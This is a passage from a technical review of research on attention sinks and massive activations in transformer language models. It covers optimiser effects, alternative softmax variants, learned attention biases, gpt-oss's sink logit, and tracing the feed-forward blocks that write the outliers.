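Kaul and colleagues argue that a dimension with small gradients gets disproportionately large steps, especially early in training, when $v$ is still a poor estimate. Its weights then grow much larger than the rest. Consistent with this, their plots of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 show that the dimensions with the largest feed-forward output weights also have unusually small values of $v$.

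However, the plots do not show whether the outliers or the small gradients came first. Because of normalisation, raising an already large value barely changes what the next block receives, so a dimension with an outlier will have small gradients whatever caused the outlier. Adam may keep the outlier growing by turning those small gradients into steps of ordinary size, even if something else started it.

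OrthoAdam runs Adam in rotated coordinates. Each parameter tensor has its own random rotation $Q$, fixed before training. OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by $Q$, computes Adam's step from the result and rotates the step back with $Q^{\top}$. The rotation is likely to spread any unusually small or large gradient over many coordinates before Adam rescales it. For example, it could turn a vector with one entry of 1,000 and 1,023 zeros into one with 1,024 entries of about 31.

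Other papers link outliers to the optimiser. *When Flat Minima Fail* reports that *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) identified Adam's per-coordinate scaling as a cause of activation outliers that build up during training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, for adapting already trained models. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, and the models degraded less under 4-bit quantisation on six of eight. The two did not always go together, since kurtosis was slightly higher with Muon on one of those six.

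### Adam is not the only condition

Kaul and colleagues trained further versions of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 for a shorter time to separate the effects of their changes. These experiments show that the optimiser cannot be the whole cause:

| Softmax | Normalisation | Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | LayerNorm | Adam | 26.9 | 264 | 1,104 |
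| Plus-one | LayerNorm | Adam | 26.5 | 245 | 649 |
| Plus-one | RMSNorm, single gain | Adam | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| Plus-one | RMSNorm, single gain | Gradient descent with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| Plus-one | RMSNorm, single gain | OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary | RMSNorm, single gain | OrthoAdam | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| Plus-one | RMSNorm, gain per dimension | OrthoAdam | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |
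| Plus-one | LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | 26.6 | 188 | 515 |

With OrthoAdam, the outliers disappeared only when the model also had softmax-plus-one and a normalisation step with one gain for the whole hidden state. Restoring either ordinary softmax or a separate gain for each dimension brought the outliers back. Separate gains also treat coordinates individually, so their effect fits the argument about axes, but the effect of ordinary softmax does not fit it, because softmax never acts on the dimensions of the hidden state. The paper's statement that adaptive optimisers are the "primary contributor" is therefore too strong.

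The gradient descent result is still impressive. That model trained for eight times as long and reached a better perplexity than the Adam models, so its low kurtosis is not a sign of poor training. But it also used softmax-plus-one. The evidence for gradient descent with ordinary softmax comes from the small models of Guo and colleagues, where the sinks remained but the large hidden states disappeared.

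He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that normalisation affects outliers even when Adam and softmax are kept. They first tried several normalisation steps, including one without learned gains, and outliers appeared with all of them. The version without gains had the highest kurtosis, so large gains can't be the root cause.

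They then removed the usual normalisation steps altogether. To keep training stable, their "Outlier Protected" block scales down what each block adds to the residual stream and limits the attention logits, usually by normalising the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, with a version of Adam, it matched the ordinary model's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis stayed at or below about 20, and in some layers the ordinary model's peak was more than 100 times higher. (Their kurtosis first averages each dimension's squared values over all tokens. It can register both kinds of outlier and does not tell them apart.)

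This result fits the third step of the 2023 argument, that the model must produce enormous values because normalisation shrinks them before they reach attention. But the block also limits the logits, among other changes, and that could matter as much as removing the normalisation.

He et al. also found that the choice of optimiser makes a difference. They combined their block with SOAP, which rescales gradients in a rotated basis. In a model the size of OPT-125M, 8-bit quantisation of weights and activations then raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 with an ordinary block and Adam.

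### Softpick, which keeps Adam

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kaul and colleagues. They changed only the softmax, trained with AdamW, and reported that both sinks and massive activations were gone. Their function is

$$\text{softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\;0)}{\sum_j \left|e^{x_j}-1\right|}$$

Softpick gives a token with a negative logit a weight of exactly zero but still counts it in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. If all the logits are negative, even by only 0.01, the head outputs exactly zero. With 128 tokens, softmax-plus-one needs logits of about −9.4 to come close to zero output. Softpick therefore removes the need for both a sink and a wide range of logits.

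Zuhri and colleagues also tried a version that leaves negative logits out of the denominator, so the weights on the positive logits sum to one. This version allows exact zeros, but the sinks remained, and after longer training the loss became worse than with softmax. Exact zeros alone were also not enough in the BERT results for clipped softmax.

They say that negative logits receive gradients because the denominator includes them. By their own formula for the derivative, this is true only while some other token has a positive logit. When a head is fully off for a query, none of that query's logits receive a gradient. Miller's objection to clipping applies here too, and so does the 2023 argument that removing this gradient should stop outliers from growing.

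The comparison used Llama-style models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters:

| | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Kurtosis | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| Largest activation | 240 | 45 | 371 | 102 |
| Perplexity per word, Wikipedia text | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy, ARC Easy (school science) | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
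| Accuracy, LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |

At 340 million parameters, Softpick greatly reduced the outliers and raised the training loss by only 0.004 compared with softmax. When quantised, the Softpick models consistently did better than the softmax models, particularly at low precision.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the method's loss gap with softmax grew to 0.12, or about 13% higher perplexity, and its accuracy was lower on all four multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. Zuhri and colleagues kept the settings they used for softmax, so tuning might recover some of the difference, but they acknowledge that the method does not seem to scale well.

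The suspected cause is the denominator. A token with a very negative logit adds almost 1 to it, so many irrelevant tokens can greatly reduce the weight of one that matters. A token with a logit of 5 gets a weight of 0.54 alongside 127 tokens with strongly negative logits, but only 0.035 alongside 4,095 of them. Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows with sequence length did not clearly improve retrieval, and it made the loss worse.

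### How the two results can both hold

Kaul and colleagues conclude that changing softmax leaves the outliers in place, and Zuhri and colleagues that it removes them, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Softmax-plus-one reduced the largest activation on the first token by 84% in GPT-2 and by 71% in the Llama 2 model. Softpick reduced the largest activation in the network by 81% in the smaller model and by 73% in the larger one.

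The starting points were very different, though. The ordinary 130-million-parameter GPT-2 reached 7,018, so an 84% reduction still left more than 1,000. The ordinary 340-million-parameter model in the Softpick study reached only 240. Kaul and colleagues used a learning rate about three times higher, which may have contributed to the gap, but the models also differ in design, data and sequence length.

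The two groups also measure kurtosis differently. Kaul and colleagues calculate it within each token's hidden state, where it cannot go much above the number of dimensions. Zuhri and colleagues pool the hidden states of all tokens, so a huge value on one rare token can push kurtosis into the tens of thousands. Removing massive activations will therefore greatly lower the pooled kurtosis, even if widespread outlier dimensions remain.

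Some outlier features may well remain, because a kurtosis of 341 is still high. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, three dimensions that are large on every token would produce about this value. This explanation is a guess from the arithmetic, because Zuhri and colleagues do not report the first token separately from the others. If it is right, both studies found that letting a head do nothing without a sink mostly removes massive activations, while the widespread outliers depend more on the optimiser and normalisation.

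*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) offers weak support for this. It compared Qwen3-1.7B with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses linear attention, which has no softmax. The linear model's weights had lower kurtosis, but activation kurtosis fluctuated about as much in both models. The models also differ in other ways, so softmax may not be responsible for the difference in weight kurtosis.

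The two kinds of outlier are not completely separate. OrthoAdam removed the widespread outliers in the Llama 2 model only when combined with softmax-plus-one, and the block designed by He and colleagues achieved low kurtosis without a new softmax or optimiser. Given these results, the no-op argument is strongest as an explanation of massive activations. On the same evidence, Miller's forecast was half right. He fixed the extra logit at 0, but a model could also learn its value for each head.

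## Attention biases as a built-in place to attend, 2024 to 2025

Softmax-plus-one in effect gives every head an extra token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero. From 2024 on, several groups let the model learn the extra token's key, its value vector or both. This extra token, called an attention bias, exists only inside one head's softmax and has no hidden state, so the model does not need a large activation in the residual stream to make it stand out.

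### One formula for the family

Suppose a head's softmax receives an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$. With $s_{ij}$ for the ordinary logits, the head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j + e^{b_i}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} + e^{b_i}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Let $\tilde{o}_i$ be the output that ordinary softmax would give. We can then rewrite the formula as

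$$o_i = g_i\, \tilde{o}_i + (1-g_i)\, v', \qquad g_i = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\ln \sum_j e^{s_{ij}} - b_i\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the share of attention that stays on real tokens. An attention bias therefore does two things. It scales down the ordinary output, much as a gate does, and it adds a multiple of $v'$. The main versions are:

| Version | Extra value $v'$ | Extra logit $b_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-plus-one | zero | always 0, because $k'$ is zero |
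| Key bias | zero | depends on the token's query |
| Sink logit | zero | one learned number per head, the same for every token |
| Key-value bias | learned | depends on the token's query |

In the first three versions $v'$ is zero, so only the scaling remains.

A learned extra logit makes it easier to switch a head off. If 128 tokens all have a logit of 0, an extra logit of about 9.4 reduces their total weight to 0.01. With softmax-plus-one, the head has to lower all the tokens' logits instead.

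### Why Sun and colleagues called massive activations biases

The key-value bias comes from the 2024 study that named massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues first noticed these activations in plots of hidden states for short sentences, then located them by running 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through several models. In LLaMA2-7B they appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The largest value in Mixtral-8x7B was 7,100, compared with a median of 0.3, and some values in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000.

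To find out what these activations do, the researchers overwrote them in the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average over the 100 sequences, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
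| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of ordinary size did no harm. The models therefore depend on the massive activations but hardly on how they vary. These activations vary little anyway. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

Sun and colleagues then split each token's attention output into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across different inputs. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to build biases into attention, where a bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, like the $b$ in $Wx + b$.

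However, the overwriting test does not show that the model needs this constant. The massive activations also maintain the attention sink, which remains when they are set to their mean. The test would give the same result if the constant were useless and the heads only needed a harmless place to attend, as in the no-op argument.

Zeroing is also less harmful in some other models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider set of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 30.42 to 30.57 in GPT-2, and it did not change in OPT-6.7B. They found no reliable way to predict which models would break. One possible reason for OPT's result is that its massive activations build up over many layers, so later layers may restore what the researchers removed at the first one.

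### GPT-2 with an explicit key and value

If models build large activations to get a constant term in attention, giving them that term directly should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned sink token at the start of every sequence, and one had a key-value bias in every head.

All three models reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations appeared in the first two models but not in the third, where the largest values grew gradually from layer to layer. The paper shows the activation sizes only in plots.

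The attention sink remained. Most of the third model's attention went to the extra key, even in the first layers.

The sink token also gives heads a fixed place to attend, but it did not help because it passes through every layer like any other token. To give it an unusual key and a small value vector, the model must first make its hidden state unusual, which massive activations do. Attention biases avoid this step because training can set $k'$ and $v'$ directly.

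The same thing happens in image models. DINOv2-reg is a vision transformer with added learned tokens called registers. In the largest version, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on the third of four registers. That register also received most of the attention from the classification token. When they replaced all register features in every layer with their averages, accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

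Three other changes to GPT-2 failed to eliminate massive activations: adding a constant vector to each head's output, adding an extra dimension to the queries and keys, and using softmax-plus-one. This last result is compatible with that of Kaul and colleagues, who found that softmax-plus-one shrank the first token's outlier but did not remove it.

### A learned key is enough

Gu and colleagues tested the parts of the bias separately. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, on 5 billion tokens. The table gives the sink ratio for the extra key and for the first real token.

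| Added to attention | Sink ratio, extra key | Sink ratio, first token | Massive activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.2% | yes | 3.73 |
| Sink token | 74.1% | 0% | yes, on the sink token | 3.72 |
| Key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | no | 3.72 |
| Key only, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | no | 3.72 |
| Value only | – | 17.5% | yes | 3.73 |

The fourth row is the most informative because $v'$ is fixed at zero, so the extra key cannot add a constant to anything. The key still absorbed the sinks and removed the massive activations without increasing the loss. These models therefore needed a place to put attention that contributes nothing, as argued in 2023, and did not need massive activations to supply a bias.

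The sink ratio for an extra key was also four times that for the first token in the ordinary model. Many heads apparently use a sink when one is provided but do not form one on their own.

Gu and colleagues next fixed $v'$ at a nonzero vector and varied its length. At length 1, 70% of heads still had their sink on the extra key. That share fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, while the share with a sink on the first token rose to 26% at length 20. The massive activations also returned. Loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout.

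This is strong causal evidence for the no-op argument. The extra key was equally available in every run, and only the vector added by attending to it changed. When that vector was large and unwanted, the models went back to turning a real token into a sink, with the large activations this requires.

When all heads shared one key-value bias, the sinks tended to return to the first token. This happened less when the heads shared a key but the value was fixed at zero, perhaps because a single learned value vector can't suit every head.

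In some other experiments, they changed the training text instead. Replacing the first token of each sequence with a random one raised the first token's sink ratio from 18% to 27%. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink mostly moved to the second, which had a ratio of 14% compared with 2% for the first. A token can evidently become a sink without having useful content, which fits the first step of the 2023 argument.

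### Outliers as scaling factors

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They trained five GPT-2 models with the same code and number of steps as Sun and colleagues. In the notation used above, the heads computed the following:

| Variant | Head's output | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | $\tilde{o}_i$ | yes |
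| Fixed bias | $\tilde{o}_i + v'$ | yes |
| Context-dependent bias | $\tilde{o}_i + (1-g_i)\,v'$ | yes |
| Key-value bias | $g_i\,\tilde{o}_i + (1-g_i)\,v'$ | no |
| Scaling factor | $S(x)\,\tilde{o}_i$ | no |

The third and fourth variants add the same bias term and differ only in whether the extra key takes attention away from the real tokens. The outliers disappeared only in the variant where it does. The last variant has no bias, only a learned factor $S(x)$ that depends on the input, and it also prevented outliers.

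An and colleagues concluded that outliers act as "context-aware scaling factors" rather than as biases. In an ordinary model, a head that puts 90% of its attention on a sink with a negligible value vector outputs only a tenth of the average of the other value vectors. The share of attention on the sink therefore sets the strength of the head's output, and this share can differ for every token.

This conflicts with the bias interpretation but fits the no-op argument well. A head performs a no-op when the factor is close to zero, and the 2023 study had already described heads that make partial updates. The scaling factor also resembles the 2023 gates. It added about 0.11 million parameters to GPT-2, the number needed for one linear gate per head if each gate reads the full hidden state.

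The experiments don't explain why softmax-plus-one did not eliminate massive activations in Sun and colleagues' GPT-2, even though it also scales the output by its own factor $g_i$. Its fixed logit may make that factor hard to bring near zero, but this is a guess, since An and colleagues did not test softmax-plus-one.

Their definition also limits what "no outliers" means. They count a value as an outlier only if it is more than 1,000 times the mean magnitude, so a residual sink 50 times larger than its neighbours would not register.

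The scaling factor did not harm performance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.95 with it and 27.24 with ordinary attention. The model with the scaling factor also learned faster at first, although the final validation losses were comparable. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised perplexity to 29.2 with the scaling factor and 93.4 without it. Deleting the smaller half of the weights raised it to 39.5 with the scaling factor and 7,236 without it. Both tests alter only the weights, so they do not show how well the model would perform with quantised activations.

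An and colleagues found no outliers in a 120-million-parameter Llama-style model with the same scaling factor.

### Attention that does not have to sum to one

An attention bias keeps softmax and gives it somewhere to send spare weight. Gu and colleagues also tried removing the constraint that creates the spare weight. In sigmoid attention, every token gets its own weight between 0 and 1, whatever the others get:

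$$o_i = \sum_j \text{sigmoid}(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

They trained this version and a second one that divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to one. The sink ratio was 0.4% without the division and 30.2% with it, compared with 18.2% for softmax. (To make the ratios comparable, they normalised the undivided version's weights when measuring it.) The loss was 3.70 without the division and 3.74 with it. Both versions use the same sigmoid, so the difference in sinks must come from requiring the weights to sum to one, not from the exponential function in softmax.

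The massive activations disappeared along with the sinks. The second and third steps of the 2023 argument trace the outliers to the wide range of logits that a no-op needs, but sigmoid attention also needs logits far from zero. For 2,048 tokens to have a total weight of 0.01, each logit must be about −12, which is about as large as the gap that softmax would need. Large logits alone therefore don't seem to produce massive activations, and sigmoid attention removes the need for one token to stand out from the rest.

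The result held at 1 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. The sink ratio fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, and there were no massive activations. But loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10, which raises perplexity by about 3%, whereas in the small model sigmoid attention had been slightly better than softmax. Two sizes are too few to tell whether the loss penalty grows with scale. An and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 with sigmoid attention, using a version that adds a fixed number to every logit, and found no outliers.

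### Where key-value biases failed

These successes came from small models with fairly short training runs. Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as Sun and colleagues reported, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 billion. They began every document with an opening marker.

In GPT-2, the key-value bias again made the massive activations much smaller. But throughout training, the model with the bias scored lower than the ordinary model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Sun and colleagues had compared only validation scores, which were equal.

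In the Llama model, the bias did not reduce the largest activation. The table also includes target variance rescaling, which holds the variance of the weights at a chosen level during training, and dynamic tanh, which replaces each normalisation step with a function that squashes every entry separately. The ratio column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Llama model, 1B | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
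|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Key-value bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Key-value bias and variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic tanh and variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues count the key-value bias as a failure because the largest value did not fall. But if the largest value and the median come from the same hidden state, the model with the bias no longer meets the usual threshold of about 1,000 times the median, because its ordinary activations have grown. This helps quantisation little, because with 255 steps between −1,512 and 1,512, each step is about 12, and a typical activation of 3.1 would still round to zero.

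The attention maps suggest that the problem was that the Llama model still formed its own sink at the opening marker, despite having a built-in one. The extra key attracted a large share of attention only in layers 3 to 6, after which attention went back to the opening marker. In GPT-2, the extra key attracted a large share of attention in all the affected layers.

Why it did so is unclear, because Gu and colleagues had removed massive activations from a Llama-style model with the same kind of bias. Their model was much smaller and trained on a twentieth of the data, and they measured its sinks without an opening marker. Any of these differences could help explain the conflicting results. A token that starts every document is especially easy to use as a sink, and longer training gives the model more time to develop one.

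Owen and colleagues tested only the version with a learned value vector. They did not try a key with its value fixed at zero, which worked for Gu and colleagues, or a separate scaling factor. Their results show that key-value biases are unreliable, but they do not show that every built-in sink is unreliable.

Accuracy fell slightly, by 0.7 points on average, mostly because of drops of 3.7 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and 2.2 on HellaSwag. Scores rose slightly on three of the seven tests. The paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs.

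Variance rescaling reduced the largest activation by 83% without changing attention, and it improved average accuracy. The size of massive activations therefore depends both on how training controls the weights and on whether heads have a place to send spare attention. Replacing normalisation with dynamic tanh reduced them even more, which fits the 2023 claim that normalisation forces the model to write huge values. Attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens in all these models.

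### The sink logit in gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two language models with a learned sink logit, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax. In formula form, the attention weights in head $h$ are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

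The sink logit has no value vector, so the weight it receives adds nothing to the output. If $b_h$ is 0, the formula is softmax-plus-one. OpenAI compares the design to softmax-plus-one and to attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 64 heads in each of 36 layers, so sink logits make up only 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters.

The sink logit, which is available at every position, may be particularly useful in these models because half their layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens. In those layers, a token far into a text cannot attend to the first token and so cannot use it as a sink. Gu and colleagues found that when a window excludes the first token, the earliest token in the window usually does not become the sink.

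A weakness of a fixed $b_h$ is that it absorbs less of the attention as the number of tokens grows. Suppose a head's real logits are all 0 and $b_h$ is 9.4. Then 128 tokens receive a total weight of about 0.01, 4,096 tokens receive about 0.25, and 131,072 tokens, the longest text the models accept, receive about 0.92. In the windowed layers the number of tokens never exceeds 128, but in the other layers a head must lower its real logits to stay off in a long text. These weights are calculated rather than measured in the trained models, which may handle long texts without difficulty.

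OpenAI's model card describes the sink logit in one sentence and reports no separate test of it. The card gives scores on mathematics, coding, health and other benchmarks, but no sink ratios, activation sizes or comparison with a model that lacks the sink logit. The models store most of their weights in about 4 bits each, but this is weak evidence about outliers in the activations, because OpenAI describes quantising only the weights and then continuing training. Qiu and colleagues later found no massive activations in GPT-OSS. The sink logit is a likely reason, given the experiments with key biases, but we cannot rule out other causes without a matching model trained on ordinary softmax.

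## Finding the responsible components by tracing and ablation, 2024 to 2026

The experiments with attention biases involved training new models. Other researchers analyzed existing models to find which components write the outlier and which use it.

### How tracing and ablation work

Tracing is simple in pre-norm models because the residual stream is a plain sum. If $h_0$ is a token's embedding and $F_j$ is the output of block $j$, the hidden state after $n$ blocks is

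$$h_n = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j$$

The equation holds for each dimension separately. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, two in each of its 32 layers, and a researcher can record how much each block adds to an outlier dimension on the first token. A block that adds thousands where the others add almost nothing is the source. An attention block's output is a sum over heads, so the same method can identify a single head. The method is harder to apply to BERT, which normalises after every addition and so rescales all earlier contributions.

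Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researcher replaces the output of a head or block with zero, or with its average over many texts, then runs the rest of the model as usual and checks whether the outlier, the sink or the loss has changed. Zeroing the output removes everything the component adds, including any constant that later layers rely on. Replacing it with the average keeps the constant and removes only what varies from text to text. The choice of replacement can determine the result, as it did for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

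It also helps to make the same change to a random component as a control, and to move a component's output to another token to see whether the effect moves with it.

### The blocks that write the outlier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, one or two early "step-up" blocks write the outlier. It stays almost constant through the middle layers, where blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more "step-down" blocks cancel it by writing a value of similar size with the opposite sign.

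The table gives the results for five of the models. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered ones are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks, as the third step of the 2023 argument suggests. In that step, however, a feed-forward block writes a large value for the attention block in the next layer. In these models, a block near the start writes the value once, and nearly every later attention block receives it.

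Attention blocks take part in the cancellation, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does it alone. The 2023 argument does not cover cancellation. A likely reason for the cancellation is the final normalisation step, just before the model predicts the next token. If a value of 2,600 remained at that point, normalisation would shrink the rest of that token's hidden state to almost nothing.

### How a feed-forward block produces a huge value

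The feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised hidden state and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changes its input for tokens that receive massive activations. The block therefore multiplies two linear functions of $x$, and its output is approximately quadratic. For an outlier dimension $k$,

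$$F(x)_k \approx x^{\top} S_k\, x \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

The matrix $S_k$ comes from the block's weights. The second approximation works because one eigenvalue of this matrix, $\lambda_k$, is far larger than the rest. The unit vector $s$ is the matching eigenvector, and the output is large only if $x$ points along it.

After normalisation, $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so $(s \cdot x)^2 = d\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. In LLaMA2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, this equals 4,096 for a token that points exactly along $s$ and averages about 1 for tokens in random directions. With an illustrative eigenvalue of 0.6, the aligned token would get an activation of nearly 2,500 and the others would average about 0.6.

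The outlier dimensions all have nearly the same direction $s$, so a token aligned with it produces massive activations in all of them at once, in ratios set by their eigenvalues. This explains why massive activations keep appearing together in the same few dimensions. It also explains why so few tokens have them, since most tokens point in other directions.

This account comes from reading the weights and recording activations, and it is most detailed for LLaMA2-7B. The other models share the general mechanism but differ in the details. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report removing a step-up block from a trained model to check the prediction, although earlier experiments that zeroed the activations show that later layers rely on what the block writes.

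### Why almost any first token triggers it

To find out which tokens trigger the amplifier, the researchers placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations there (31,887 of 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B), but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't produce them at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values.

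The causal mask makes the first position special. Since the first token attends only to itself, the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1) = \Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1$$

In head $h$, $W_V^{(h)}$ produces each token's value vector and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps the head's output back to the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed matrix to it, while later tokens usually receive a mixture of value vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this fixed matrix steers the first token towards the trigger direction.

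This can only be part of the explanation, because a fixed matrix generally gives different outputs for different inputs. The 32,000 embeddings probably end up pointing the same way because they share a component that the early layers amplify. The exceptions fit this guess, since an embedding that training has barely changed may lack that component.

The explanation also fits Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink disappears when a text repeats a single token, because attention then gives every position the same output as the first position.

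Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm, so their normalised hidden states are unusually large in the early layers. As a result, in many heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them, and the attention block processes them much like a first token.

### One layer or several?

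Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the outlier to an early feed-forward block, but they gave a larger role to the normalisation step before it. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, the first token begins to stand out after normalisation, and the feed-forward block then sharply amplifies the difference. When they examined the two components separately, they found that the feed-forward block was the main source of the outlier, while normalisation affected its size.

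The two accounts can be reconciled. RMSNorm scales every token's hidden state to the same length before applying the learned gains. The first token can come out longer only if more of its hidden state lies in dimensions with large gains, which Shi and colleagues found in layer 7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues include the gains in the feed-forward weights, so in their account the same effect is part of the alignment with the trigger direction. The amplifier is quadratic, so doubling the input's length quadruples the output's size.

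The claim that a single layer is responsible may be too strong. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, 8 and 10, in layers 4 and 5.

Qwen3-4B does not use a special opening marker, so its first token can be any ordinary word. But Shi and colleagues found that, from layer 7 onwards, the first token's hidden state had nearly the same direction for different inputs. The outlier evidently does not depend on a fixed opening marker.

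### What the attention heads receive

Normalisation then turns these tokens into almost identical inputs for attention. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations had quite different hidden states before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it. This supports the earlier calculation that a huge outlier matters mainly because it shrinks everything else in the hidden state.

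Heads compute keys from the normalised hidden state, so these tokens also have nearly constant keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the 128-entry keys usually vary in only one or two directions. These keys give every later head a fixed target that it can learn to attend to or ignore. In their example of a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to other keys, while in a head without a sink they are about equally far from both.

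That last comparison is weak evidence because it relies on two-dimensional t-SNE plots of one head of each kind, and t-SNE can distort distances.

Shi and colleagues tested how much the model needs the constant input by masking part of it. From layer 7 onwards, they zeroed some dimensions of the attention input that have large normalisation gains. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no further training, average accuracy on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the model does not need its sinks at full strength.

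### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced this mechanism from the first layer to the attention weights in the smallest version of the model, which has 124 million parameters. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. It also adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to each head's queries.

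If we multiply out the product of a query and a key, one of the terms is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K\, x_j)$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys. This term depends on the token $j$ that receives the attention but is the same for every token that gives it. A large $\Delta_1$ therefore draws attention to the first position from everywhere in the text.

In GPT-2, the first token's position vector produces a large $\Delta_1$. The first layer's feed-forward block turns this vector into one whose values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 are all more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, the query biases and key matrices together respond most strongly to these dimensions.

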